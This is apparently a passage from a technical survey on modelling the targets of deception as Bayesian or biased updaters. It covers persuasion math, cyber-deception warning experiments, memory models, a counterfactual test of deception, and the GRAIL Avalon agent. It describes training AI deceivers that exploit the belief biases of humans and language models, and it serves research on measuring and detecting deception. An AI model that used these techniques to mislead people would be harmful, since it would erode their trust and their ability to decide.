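This test mainly finds deceptions that work better on the model than on the real target. Suppose the real target trusts anyone who has once admitted a mistake, and the model leaves this out. The deceiver has no reason to admit one, so the test won't reveal the weakness. The modeller should therefore train a second deceiver on the target's measured beliefs, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their impostors. If the second deceiver misleads the target much more than the first, the model is missing a weakness that a deceiver could exploit. A safety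 researcher would care most about this gap, because a model that misses a weakness makes the target look safer than it is.

Both deceivers need several independent training runs, since different runs may find different errors. The original Rescue the General experiment used four runs per group, which would probably be too few here to measure anything but a large gap. The second deceiver may also learn to prefer actions that scored well only because of noise in the measured beliefs. To prevent this, the modeller can measure the final beliefs again in fresh games.

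If the model fails, the modeller can add the deceiver's games to the data, fit the model again and train a new deceiver. If new likelihoods remove the error and the next deceiver can't bring it back, a misspecified Bayesian is a reasonable description of the target, at least for the actions available in that game. If every new deceiver finds another large error, new likelihoods alone are probably not enough. It is worth letting the target learn as well only at that point, because if the target changed during the first test, the modeller couldn't tell a bad model from an outdated one.

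## Work out what the error costs

Once a modeller has measured how far a target's beliefs are from the Bayesian ones, the next step is to find out whether the difference matters. The loss from using a wrong model is the payoff of the best plan against the real target, minus the payoff of the plan based on the wrong model against that same target. The same error in belief can lose nearly all of the best plan's payoff or none of it, depending on how the target turns beliefs into actions.

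### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, starts with a 0.30 probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the outcome honestly. This is persuasion rather than deception, because the prosecutor commits to an investigation whose design the judge knows, and never needs to lie. But like a deceiver, the prosecutor chooses evidence using a model of how someone else will respond to it.

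Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that reveals the truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. This happens with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.60. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 and the judge convicts. The other outcome proves innocence. No investigation can do better against a Bayesian judge, because the judge's belief must average 0.30 across outcomes and so can be 0.5 or higher at most 60% of the time.

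Now suppose the judge has linear under-reaction with λ = 0.8. After the incriminating outcome, the judge's belief is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, and the judge acquits. The predicted belief is off by only 0.04, but the conviction rate is zero instead of 0.60.

The prosecutor can fix this by aiming for a higher Bayesian posterior, x. The judge convicts if 0.30 + 0.8 × (x − 0.30) is at least 0.5, which requires x to be at least 0.55. At x = 0.55, the investigation points to guilt for 35% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, and the conviction rate is 0.30/0.55 = 0.545. A Bayesian judge would convict just as often, because 0.55 is above the 0.5 threshold. The table gives the conviction rates for several investigations and judges.

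| Bayesian posterior aimed at | Bayesian judge | Judge with λ = 0.8 | Judge with λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the second row, the Bayesian model overestimates the belief of the judge with λ = 0.8 by 0.05. This error is larger than the one in the first row, but it does not change the verdict.

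A margin of 0.05 lowers the conviction rate by 0.055 if the judge is Bayesian, while leaving it out lowers the rate by 0.545 if the judge has λ = 0.8. If the prosecutor doesn't know which of the two will hear the case, the margin raises the expected conviction rate whenever the chance of the judge with λ = 0.8 is above 1 in 11. Protecting against larger errors lowers the conviction rate further, to 0.429 for λ = 0.5. If λ is below 2/7, even proof of guilt doesn't convince the judge.

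The same problem arises beyond this example. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whenever the best signal leaves the receiver uncertain, the receiver is effectively indifferent between two actions. Optimising against an exact Bayesian model therefore tends to produce plans that a small error can ruin. In Rescue the General, under-reaction mostly preserved the ranking of red's actions, because red earned a bonus for every change in belief. The prosecutor earns nothing until the belief reaches 0.5, so under-reaction reverses the ranking of the first two investigations.

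The direction of the error also matters. Suppose a wolf lets a villager's suspicion rise to a predicted 0.49 because the villager will vote against the wolf at 0.5. The plan is safer if the villager under-reacts to the evidence, but even a slight over-reaction can push suspicion past 0.5 and cause the vote the wolf was trying to avoid.

### When actions change gradually

Suppose instead that the judge sets a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wants the fine to be as large as possible. The first investigation moves the λ = 0.8 judge's belief to 0.46 or 0.06, for an average of 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.30. A Bayesian judge's average belief is also 0.30, whatever the investigation. The error in the belief model doesn't change the prosecutor's expected payoff, because linear under-reaction preserves the martingale property and the expected payoff depends only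 on the average belief.

Most targets are probably somewhere between these extremes. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, model the choice between two actions with a smooth curve. With one of the settings they plot, a judge with belief b would convict with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−5(2b − 1))),

which is 0.27 at a belief of 0.4, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 0.6. If the judge is Bayesian, the prosecutor should now aim at a posterior of about 0.68. This gives a conviction rate of 0.38, compared with 0.30 for an investigation that aims at 0.5. Against a judge with λ = 0.8 and the same curve, the plan that aims at 0.68 earns 0.333 and the best possible plan earns 0.340. The wrong belief model now costs less than 0.01, compared with 0.545 when the judge had a sharp threshold.

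Tang and Ho also tested how people respond by asking 400 online workers 20 questions each about two urns. The workers knew the probability of each urn and its mix of red and blue balls, saw one ball, and guessed which urn it came from. The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for the other. Tang and Ho chose the mixes so that a red ball produced the same Bayesian posteriors in both groups, from 0.2 to 0.9.

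The two groups behaved differently, and the share of workers choosing urn X rose gradually with the posterior. Bayesian workers who always chose the likelier urn would have behaved identically in both groups and switched abruptly at a posterior of 0.5. In the group with the higher prior, the best of the mixes for a sender who wanted workers to choose X produced a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7, whereas a sender planning for Bayesian workers would have aimed for 0.5.

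But the smooth curve describes a population. It could come from people who each have a sharp but different threshold, or from people who each choose somewhat randomly. A sender who faces a stranger can use the curve in either case. A sender who plays the same target repeatedly may be facing a sharp threshold, and should measure it before relying on a small margin.

### Finding the best plan for a known bias

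The prosecutor's problem can be solved with a graph of the payoff against the judge's posterior. The payoff is zero below 0.5 and one from there on. Each outcome of an investigation corresponds to a point on the graph. If there are two outcomes, the average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their points. The best investigation is the one whose line is highest at the prior. Here that line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.30 is 0.60. Economists call this method *concavification* because it amounts to finding the smallest concave function that is never below the graph.

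*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that the method, although it relies on the martingale property, still works for a biased target whenever the target's belief is a fixed distortion of the Bayesian posterior. The distortion may depend on the prior but not on the rest of the signal. The sender plots the payoff from the distorted belief against the Bayesian posterior. For the judge with λ = 0.8, the jump moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and the height of the best line at 0.30 falls to 0.545.

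De Clippel and Zhang also give an exact test for such rules. Multiplying all the likelihoods of the observed outcome by a common factor must not change the new belief, and the new belief must not depend on which other outcomes were possible. Rules that pass include linear and log-odds under-reaction, base-rate neglect, Cripps's divisible rules and Bayesian updating from a wrong prior. If the sender is unsure which of several such rules the target follows, the method still works with the average of their graphs.

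One rule that fails the test is *correlation neglect*, which means treating copies of the same evidence as independent. Suppose two experts report the same laboratory result and the judge counts it twice. The result can then indicate guilt for 65% of innocent defendants and still bring the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5, so the conviction rate rises to 0.76. With five experts, it rises to 0.89. A modeller who assumed a Bayesian judge would have calculated a maximum of 0.60.

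Some standard conclusions fail even for rules that pass the test. One is the *revelation principle*, which allows a sender to replace any signal with a recommended action. Suppose player 3 is the wolf with probability 0.5 and players 1 and 2 with probability 0.25 each. A speaker who knows which player is the wolf truthfully says either "1 or 3" or "2 or 3", choosing at random if the wolf is player 3. A Bayesian listener's belief that player 3 is the wolf stays at 0.5 after either statement. A listener with β = 2 squares the likelihoods, so its belief falls to 0.125/0.375 = 0.33.

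If this listener votes against player 3 at any belief above 0.4, both statements prevent the vote. The revelation principle, under which the speaker could say "don't vote against player 3" every time instead, fails here. A message that never varies carries no information, so the listener would stay at 0.5 and vote. A deceiver that searched only among recommendations would therefore miss the better plan. De Clippel and Zhang prove that with three or more possible states, the principle can fail for every β other than 1.

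Whether biased targets are easier to persuade also depends on the bias and the situation. Someone who never updates is the hardest to persuade, and someone who believes whatever they hear is the easiest. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two different updating rules both distort the Bayesian posterior reversibly, neither is better for the sender in every situation.

In their example, an employee, Abe, investigates a new venture that has an even chance of succeeding. Abe gains 1 from running a good venture and loses 2 from running a bad one. The manager prefers a bolder colleague once the estimated probability of success passes 0.8, so Abe has to keep the manager's estimate from going above that. With a Bayesian manager, Abe's best expected payoff is 0.25. A manager with λ = 0.9 still puts the probability at 0.8 when the Bayesian posterior is 0.83, so Abe can reveal a little more and earn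 0.30.

A bias can also help the target. A Bayesian judge facing the prosecutor's best investigation reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, no better than acquitting everyone. A judge with λ = 0.8 is right 75% of the time if the prosecutor knows about the bias, because the prosecutor then has to provide better evidence. If the prosecutor wrongly assumes the judge is Bayesian, the biased judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

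### When the modeller knows only that the error is small

Often the modeller assumes a limit on the size of the judge's bias without specifying its form. If the judge's belief could be anywhere within ε of the Bayesian one, de Clippel and Zhang advise the prosecutor to aim for a Bayesian belief of 0.5 + ε. The conviction rate is then 0.30/(0.5 + ε), which for small ε is about 1.2ε lower than with a Bayesian judge.

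Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, prove a more general bound. Their target picks an action whose expected payoff, judged by the Bayesian posterior, is at most s below that of the best action. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A target that acts optimally on a belief within ε of the Bayesian one meets this condition with s = 2ε. Let p be the smallest prior probability of any state, and Δ the smallest amount that the target can lose by choosing a wrong action in a known state. If s is less than pΔ, the sender can guarantee itself a payoff within

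s / (pΔ)

of the best payoff against a perfectly rational Bayesian. The sender also can't exceed that payoff by more than the same amount, even if the target's errors are as favourable to the sender as possible.

The proof gives every plan a margin in the same way. The best plan can be written as a set of recommended actions. With a small probability α, the sender replaces the recommendation with whatever action is truly best for the target. This lowers the sender's payoff by at most α and makes each recommendation better for the target than any alternative by at least αpΔ. If α is just above s/(pΔ), a target that tolerates a loss of s will still follow every recommendation.

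For the prosecutor, p is 0.30 and Δ is 1. An ε of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, which guarantees a conviction rate of only 0.27, although the prosecutor can get 0.545. The bound is loose because it holds for any number of states and actions. It also applies only to a plan with a margin, so the prosecutor's original plan can still earn nothing.

Chen and Lin require that each state has a single best action for the target, and that each action is the single best one in some state. Without this condition, there may be no margin large enough. Their example has two equally likely states. The sender gains 1 if the target takes the first action in the first state, and the target gains 1 if it takes the second action in the second state. All other payoffs are zero. If the sender reveals the state and the target breaks ties in the sender's favour, the sender averages 0.5. But the target loses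 nothing by always taking the second action, which leaves the sender with zero whatever it reveals. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) also assumes this worst case, in which the target picks the nearly optimal action that hurts the sender most.

The upper bound means that small errors can't make a target much easier to exploit in a single exchange, but it may not hold for a target that is still learning. Chen and Lin also study a receiver that doesn't know the sender's current plan and learns from earlier rounds how to respond. They find a case in which the sender does much better than it would against a Bayesian. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that the upper bound holds again under a stronger kind of learning, in which the receiver has no *swap regret*. This means that in hindsight it couldn't have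 gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, study smooth payoffs. They call a receiver almost Bayesian if its belief lies in some neighbourhood of the Bayesian one, however the receiver arrived at it, and the sender prepares for the worst belief in that neighbourhood. In the one-dimensional version of their example, the truth x is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be kx and loses the squared distance between the two. If the receiver's estimate can be off by up to ε, the sender's expected loss rises by

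ε² + 2ε |1 − k| × (average size of the Bayesian estimate).

With k = 2, the sender wants the receiver to believe the value is twice what it really is. Against a Bayesian, the sender loses 1 by telling the truth and 4 by saying nothing. With ε = 0.1, these losses rise to 1.17 and 4.01, so telling the truth is still much better than silence. Unlike in the prosecutor's case, a small error adds only a small loss, and the original plan doesn't need to change.

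Larger errors can change the best strategy. When k = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, a sender facing a Bayesian should reveal x, for a loss of 0.16 compared with 0.36 for silence. Against the almost-Bayesian receiver, revealing x gives a loss of 0.58 and silence 0.52, so silence is better. But revealing x only when it is above 1.6 or below −1.6 lowers the loss to 0.50. The benefit of revealing x grows with x², while the harm from a misreading grows only with |x|, so large values are worth revealing.

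When states are normally distributed and the receiver is Bayesian, some *linear* policy is always optimal, meaning one whose message is a linear function of the state, possibly with added noise. Massicot and Langbort show that this fails for almost-Bayesian receivers, although linear policies remain close to the best. They also find that the sender reveals less as the receiver becomes less Bayesian, which harms the receiver. The slow judge got better evidence because the prosecutor had to cross a threshold, whereas here there is no threshold and the sender protects itself by revealing less.

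### Evidence spread over time

All the plans so far send a single signal. That is enough against a Bayesian target, because one signal can produce the same beliefs as any sequence of signals. But *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that a sender can gain from using a sequence when the target has linear under-reaction. A modeller who assumes Bayes' rule has no reason to look for such plans.

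For the judge with λ = 0.8, the best single investigation leads to conviction with probability 0.545 and otherwise proves innocence. A Bayesian judge would then be permanently certain of innocence, but this judge's belief falls only to 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The prosecutor can then order a second test that always detects guilt and wrongly points to guilt in 4.1% of innocent cases. If this test points to guilt, the Bayesian posterior starting from 0.06 is 0.61, so the judge moves to 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.50 and convicts. The second test raises the overall conviction rate to 0.564, and all the extra convictions are of people the first investigation had cleared.

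In Azrieli and Das's own version, the prior is 0.25, λ is 0.5, and the best single investigation convicts with probability 1/3. A sequence of investigations can't raise that probability above 0.625, however long it is. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's average belief can't rise above 0.25, so the belief can reach 0.5 in at most half of those cases. Even if every guilty defendant is convicted, the conviction rate is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

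Some errors that are harmless with a single signal become harmful over a sequence. With the proportional fine, linear under-reaction made no difference to the prosecutor. Suppose the prior and λ are both 0.5 and the payoff is again the target's belief. Any single signal gives the sender an average payoff of 0.5. If the sender reveals the truth and then repeats it only when it is favourable, the target's belief ends at 0.25 or 0.875, for an average of 0.5625. Azrieli and Das describe a longer plan whose average approaches 0.635. The sender never says anything false, but exploits the target's tendency to move further when evidence arrives in pieces.

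Kobayashi (2026) shows in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that, under some regularity conditions, the sender is indifferent between one signal and several in every situation if and only if the target's updating rule is divisible in Cripps's sense. A modeller can therefore treat all the evidence as a single signal under log-odds under-reaction but not under linear under-reaction, even though the two can produce nearly the same beliefs after one signal. For a judge with log-odds under-reaction (β = 0.8), the best single investigation leads to conviction with probability 0.543, almost the same as under linear under-reaction (λ = 0.8), but a second test can't raise that probability.

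Under base-rate neglect with an exponent of 0.8 on the prior odds, every update pulls the judge's belief towards 0.5, even when the evidence is uninformative. A prosecutor who goes straight to the best single investigation gets a conviction rate of 0.66. Five uninformative reports beforehand raise it to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.95. Kobayashi regards such extreme results as unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of steps or choosing another rule. A real judge seems unlikely to discount the base rate again after every uninformative report.

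These results also depend on how the bias accumulates over several signals. Azrieli and Das apply it after each signal, starting from the target's latest belief. If the target instead updated correctly and distorted only its final belief, sending signals in sequence would give the sender no advantage. If each distortion pulled the belief back towards the original prior, a sequence could still help, but probably less. A modeller can distinguish these cases by giving the target the same favourable evidence several times and recording its belief each time. With a prior of 0.5, λ = 0.5 and conclusive evidence, a target that starts from its latest belief moves to 0.75 and then 0.875, whereas one that returns to the original prior stays at 0.75.

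## Choose another model when Bayes' rule fails

When the error in a Bayesian model is unacceptable, the modeller should look for the smallest change that removes it. Larger changes can let the model describe more kinds of target, but they require more data and make it harder to predict how the target will respond to an unfamiliar deception.

### Correct the likelihoods

The smallest change is to keep Bayes' rule but replace the modeller's likelihoods with the target's own. This is enough for any misspecified Bayesian, such as the credulous listener or a network whose opponents have changed since its training. In simple cases it needs very little data. Three accurately measured beliefs were enough to reconstruct the credulous listener's likelihoods.

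Changing the likelihoods can also explain some behaviour that doesn't look Bayesian. One target in an earlier example ignored a second accusation from the same speaker, so its belief stayed at 0.60 when the model predicted 0.84. The modeller can account for this by letting the likelihoods depend on what the speaker has already said. If the target thinks that someone who has accused X will do so again with probability 0.9, whatever X's role, the second accusation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the belief stays at 0.60.

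The number of likelihoods grows quickly, though. Ten kinds of message and two roles require 20, or 200 if each likelihood also depends on the speaker's previous message. With that many likelihoods the model can fit almost any set of games, so the modeller has to test it on new ones. No fixed set of likelihoods can describe a target whose final belief depends on whether it receives the same evidence all at once or in pieces.

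### Add exponents

If the target consistently updates too little or too much, or gives the prior too little weight, the modeller can raise the prior odds to the power γ and the likelihood ratio to the power β, using the exponents from Grether's regression. To estimate these exponents, the modeller needs to measure the target's beliefs from several priors and after evidence of several strengths.

*Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* derives this rule from an agent that chooses its new belief by balancing closeness to the prior against fit to the evidence. Equal weights give Bayes' rule. An agent that doubts its likelihoods puts a weight λ below 1 on the evidence. It may also like or dislike being uncertain, which a second number μ describes (negative if it likes uncertainty). For μ below 1, the exponents are

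γ = 1/(1 − μ) and β = λ/(1 − μ).

A target with γ = 1 and β = 0.8 therefore acts as if it distrusted the evidence (λ = 0.8). A target with γ = 0.8 and β = 0.8 acts as if it trusted the evidence fully but avoided certainty (λ = 1, μ = −0.25). Both make the same first update from a belief of 0.5, so an experiment in which every update starts from 0.5 can't tell them apart.

When γ isn't 1, the order of the evidence matters. Suppose a listener with γ = 0.8 and β = 1 starts with a belief of 0.30 and hears two speakers, only one of whom accuses X. It ends at 0.38 if the accusation comes first and at 0.42 if it comes last, while a correct Bayesian ends at 0.33 either way. So the modeller has to know exactly when the listener updates. A single β also can't describe people who over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, or language models that respond less as a game goes on. Letting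 β vary would help, but estimating each new parameter takes more data.

### A defence designed for rational attackers

Even with adjusted likelihoods and exponents, the model still represents the target as weighing the evidence by some regular calculation. A series of computer security experiments gives reason to doubt that some people do this.

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) had people play an employee who tries to steal data from one of six computers. Two analysts each watch one computer at a time. The player sees how often the analysts watch each computer and how many points a successful attack earns and a failed one loses. After the player picks a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is watching it. The player then attacks, or withdraws for zero points. Each person played four rounds of 25 trials.

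The warning always appears when an analyst is watching and sometimes when nobody is. If the analysts watch a computer with probability m, the probability of a false warning when nobody is watching is

(penalty × m) / (reward × (1 − m)).

If the analysts watch a computer 36% of the time, and the reward and penalty are 5 points each, the formula gives 0.36/0.64 = 0.56. False warnings therefore appear in 0.56 × 0.64 = 36% of trials, as often as true ones. An attack after a warning is equally likely to win or lose 5 points, so its expected payoff is zero. A perfectly rational attacker is indifferent, and the design assumes that it withdraws.

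| Condition | Participants | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings, with the share of false ones stated | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |

The warnings reduced attacks, but much less than predicted. People who saw a warning still attacked a little over 70% of the time. Telling them how often the warnings were false made no clear difference, so wrong likelihoods probably weren't the main problem.

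But these attack rates don't show that the players were irrational. Attacking after a warning earns as many points on average as not attacking, so a correct Bayesian could do it every time. The prediction of 33% depends entirely on how attackers break ties, and the prosecutor's plan failed against a slightly biased judge because it also relied on a tie. The players' total points also didn't differ between the conditions.

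A later experiment, reported by Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, gives stronger evidence. 99 people played against a defence that could switch to blocks of ten trials in which every warning was true. About 44% of the players attacked in at least 95% of trials, even though almost all of their blocks were truthful. An attack after a true warning always loses points, so a Bayesian who learned from these losses would have stopped. Almost a quarter of this group said afterwards that they had ignored the warnings. Making the warnings more reliable, as the prosecutor did with the evidence, would not have deterred them.

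### Predict the next belief with a network

A modeller who can't find a simple rule can train a network to predict the target's next belief from its current belief and the history of the game. The training data can be a role predictor's outputs, stated probabilities, or beliefs decoded from activations. Such a network could learn that the target ignores repeated accusations even if the modeller hadn't noticed. Aitchison and colleagues' deceiver already had a network that predicted the target's current belief, so predicting the next one would be a small extension.

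The closest test of this approach predicted actions instead of beliefs. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues used the same security game to collect 17,786 cases in which a player saw a warning. They trained a decision tree and a neural network to predict whether the player would attack, given the reward, the penalty, how often the analysts watched the computer and how often its warnings appeared.

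The network predicted individual cases poorly. In the first round it was 78% accurate, the same as predicting an attack every time, and in the fourth round it was again no better than that rule. But its estimated probabilities were useful for choosing how often to warn. Cooney and colleagues designed defences that gave fewer warnings and sometimes gave none even when an analyst was watching. Reducing warnings by a quarter on every computer worked better than the design for rational attackers, and using the tree or the network to set a separate rate for each computer worked better still. The network-based defence tended to give more warnings on less attractive computers and fewer on popular ones.

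The modeller's choice of what to include mattered as much as the learning method. An earlier design learned how players responded to the share of false warnings but ignored how often they saw any warning. It warned too often and did significantly worse than the design for rational attackers. Cooney and colleagues also prove that giving fewer warnings in this way to fit real people makes the defender worse off against a perfectly rational attacker.

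The main drawback of using a network to model beliefs is that it can be unreliable on unfamiliar histories, which a deceiver may seek out. Training the network only to correct the Bayesian prediction, with a penalty for large corrections, can limit this problem. Where data are scarce, the prediction then tends to stay close to the Bayesian one instead of being arbitrary. The fit-then-deceive test is still essential, because a flexible network may make errors that nobody would think to look for.

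### Model what the target remembers

*Instance-based learning* is a theory of how people decide from experience. A model built on it stores the situation, action and outcome of each encounter as an instance. To evaluate an action, it averages the outcomes of similar instances, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. In the version that Cranford and colleagues used, an instance that occurred once, t trials ago, has a weight proportional to 1/√t, adjusted for similarity and random noise. The model attacks if the average outcome of attacking is above zero.

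Suppose a player attacked after a warning two trials ago and won 5 points, then did it again one trial ago and lost 5. Ignoring noise and any other memories, the weights are 0.71 and 1, and the average is

(0.71 × 5 − 1 × 5) / 1.71 = −0.86,

so the model withdraws. But people also tend to remember what they expected. If the model stores its expectation of winning 5 points in the last trial as another instance, the average becomes

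(0.71 × 5 + 1 × 5 − 1 × 5) / 2.71 = 1.31,

and it attacks again. The expected win cancels the actual loss. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, report that the model attacked in only about 49% of trials without stored expectations, compared with about 79% for both people and the full model.

Across 1,000 simulated players, the full model's attack rate on each trial was typically within 0.04 of the real players' rate. The model also produced a similar range of players, from those who mostly obeyed the warnings to those who always attacked. Cranford and colleagues used standard parameter values instead of fitting them, but they had changed the model's structure after seeing how people played, so the match isn't an independent prediction. When the model included the stated share of false warnings, it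 predicted too few attacks, with an error of 0.13. Leaving that information out brought the error back down to 0.04.

The model can also track an individual by using that person's choices and outcomes in place of its own. In a sample of 100 people, it then correctly predicted 86% to 91% of decisions in each round. Always predicting an attack would have been right about 79% of the time, so the improvement is moderate.

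The defence with truthful blocks was effectively a test of this model under deception. It used a simplified version of the model to estimate how likely each player was to attack after a warning, and switched to truthful blocks when rebuilding trust seemed worthwhile. Cranford and colleagues found that the defender did only marginally better than with the original warnings, and much worse than their simulations had predicted. The model was accurate for the 56% of players who attacked less than 95% of the time, but inaccurate for the rest. A version that ignored warnings attacked in 96% of trials and matched those remaining players well, although Cranford and colleagues built it after seeing the results.

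A memory model is useful when people play repeatedly and see the outcome each time. The modeller needs a record of each player's choices and outcomes, and has to decide which features of a situation people remember. The model produces an expected payoff but no estimate of the target's beliefs, so the modeller can't use it to distinguish a player who disbelieves a warning from one who believes it and attacks anyway. It may also transfer badly to language models. In Sobotka and colleagues' matrix game, the opponent's first and last actions were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, whereas a memory that simply fades would favour only the recent ones.

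### Do without an update rule

A study that asks only whether deception occurred doesn't need to predict beliefs. Ward and colleagues' definition can be tested by rerunning the same situation with something changed. For the accusation example, the experimenter would make three checks:

- *Does the listener believe that X is a wolf?* Tell the listener X's role for certain, once as wolf and once as innocent. The listener believes that X is a wolf if its actual vote matches its vote in the "wolf" run and it votes differently in the "innocent" run.
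- *Did the speaker intend the vote?* Fix the listener's vote against X in advance, whatever anyone says. If the speaker then no longer accuses X, getting that vote was its reason for the accusation.
- *Does the speaker believe the accusation?* Repeat the belief test on the speaker.

The speaker deceives the listener if X is innocent, the listener believes X is guilty, and the speaker intended the vote but doesn't believe the accusation. This definition excludes accidents, such as when a submarine misleads the receiver by sending the true location of a minefield over a noisy channel.

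This method requires no prior or likelihoods and works regardless of how the target updates its beliefs. But the experimenter must be able to rerun the target, which is easy with a network and usually impossible with a person. Ward and colleagues also warn that behaviour may not reveal beliefs. For example, a listener that abstains no matter what it knows about X would have no belief about X under this definition.

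The method also can't detect partial deception. If the listener votes against X only when its belief is above 0.5, a lie that raises that belief from 0.30 to 0.41 doesn't change its vote, so the test misses it. The experimenter also still has to choose what to compare the deceptive act with. In Ward and colleagues' war game, a weak signaller that defends avoids an attack that would have followed a retreat. But if the target had received no signal, it still wouldn't have attacked, because 90% of signallers are strong.

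### Make the agent itself more Bayesian

A designer can also change the target so that the Bayesian description fits. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) does this for Avalon with an agent called GRAIL. In the paper's version of the game, two of the six players are secretly evil and can sabotage any quest whose team they join.

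GRAIL's beliefs come from a *factor graph*, a network of variables linked by probabilities and constraints, such as the rule that exactly two players are evil. The probabilities come from a small neural network that estimates each player's role from the teams, votes and quest results. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 past games, but found that 2,500 to 5,000 were enough. A language model writes GRAIL's messages. It also rates the discussion, but only as grounds for higher, lower or unchanged suspicion of a player, and the program turns this rating into a small shift in the prior. A fixed rule approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil.

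Teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games on average against four kinds of evil team, playing 20 games against each. Teams using DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, won 71%, a difference that could easily be chance, but they generated more than ten times as much text. Without the language model's hints, GRAIL still won 75% of its games with a language model of only 8 billion parameters. Taking beliefs straight from the language model worked much worse when the model was small.

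Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL in games with 44 human participants. Three agents and one person played on the good side against two people, who didn't know that any players were artificial. The good side won 67% of 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of 15 games with OpenAI's o4-mini (p = 0.054). The difference is promising but not conclusive, and current language models are much stronger than those in the comparison.

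A Bayesian description fits GRAIL largely by construction. Its fixed rule makes its votes follow from its beliefs, unlike the votes of Gao and colleagues' Werewolf agents. The fit isn't exact, because GRAIL's algorithm compares the single most likely assignment of roles in which a player is evil with the most likely one in which that player is good. Suppose exactly one of three players is evil, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The posterior for the first player is 0.4, but this method compares 0.4 with 0.3 and gives 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. A rule that rejects anyone above 0.5 would reject this player, who is probably good.

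The likelihoods can also be wrong. GRAIL learned them from past games, so a deceiver who plays differently from the evil players in those games can mislead it, just as the predictor trained with 30% liars was misled when the share rose to 60%. GRAIL's beliefs were less certain against people than against artificial opponents, which Rahimirad and colleagues attribute to people being better at deception. GRAIL also plays only the good side. Researchers can learn little from its results about how an ordinary language model would respond to the same lie, so this approach suits a designer who wants a target that is harder to deceive, not a researcher studying existing targets.

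### Why a departure from Bayes' rule may help

Making a target more Bayesian can make its beliefs worse if its likelihoods are wrong. If the credulous listener under-reacted with β = 0.5, it would end at 0.44 after an accusation and 0.21 after silence, much closer to the correct 0.41 and 0.23 than its usual 0.60 and 0.14. Its extra log loss would fall from 0.047 to 0.002. A designer who measured this β and reset it to 1 would undo almost all of that benefit. Some statisticians discount evidence on purpose to protect against wrong likelihoods, according to *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*.

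*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* proves a stronger result for linear under-reaction. The agent considers several models of its evidence, all of which may be wrong, and reacts less to each new observation than to the last, for example by putting a weight of 1/n on the nth Bayesian update. Its predictions approach those of the best *mixture* of its models, whereas a Bayesian's predictions approach those of the best single model.

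Suppose a listener thinks that either 30% or 60% of speakers are liars, but the true share is 40%. It watches speakers talk about players it knows to be innocent. It expects 32% of speakers to accuse the player if 30% are liars and 44% if 60% are, but the actual rate is 36%. A Bayesian listener becomes certain that 30% are liars, because that model is closer to the truth, and keeps predicting 32%. The linear listener settles on weights of 2/3 for the 30% model and 1/3 for the 60% model, so it correctly predicts 36%.

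*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* emphasises that under-reaction alone doesn't give the long-run benefit. With a constant exponent β below 1, the listener would become certain of the same model as the Bayesian, only more slowly, so the exponent can protect a target in a short game.

The linear rule limits the agent's error when Bayes' rule fails, but does worse when Bayes' rule would have worked. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to learn which of two states is true from a signal that appears with probability 2/3 in the true state. If the agent thinks this probability is 1/10 in the true state and 9/10 in the other, a Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the linear agent still gives the true state a probability of 7/24. If the agent instead thinks the probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the linear agent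 stops at 17/24.

These results assume that observations are independent and come from a process that never changes. A deceiver can change its behaviour in response to the target, so the linear rule might not do better against one.

### What a study should report

A study that models its target as Bayesian should report:

- *The demand on the model.* Which of the five demands does the study rely on, from the direction of an update to the target's expectations about its own beliefs?
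- *The assumed likelihoods.* What are they, and do they come from the current game, the target's training or the target's own estimates?
- *The measured gap.* How far are the target's beliefs from the Bayesian ones, early and late in the game, and how noisy are the measurements?
- *A non-Bayesian comparison.* Does a model with fitted exponents, or a small network, predict the target's beliefs better in games that the modeller didn't use for fitting?
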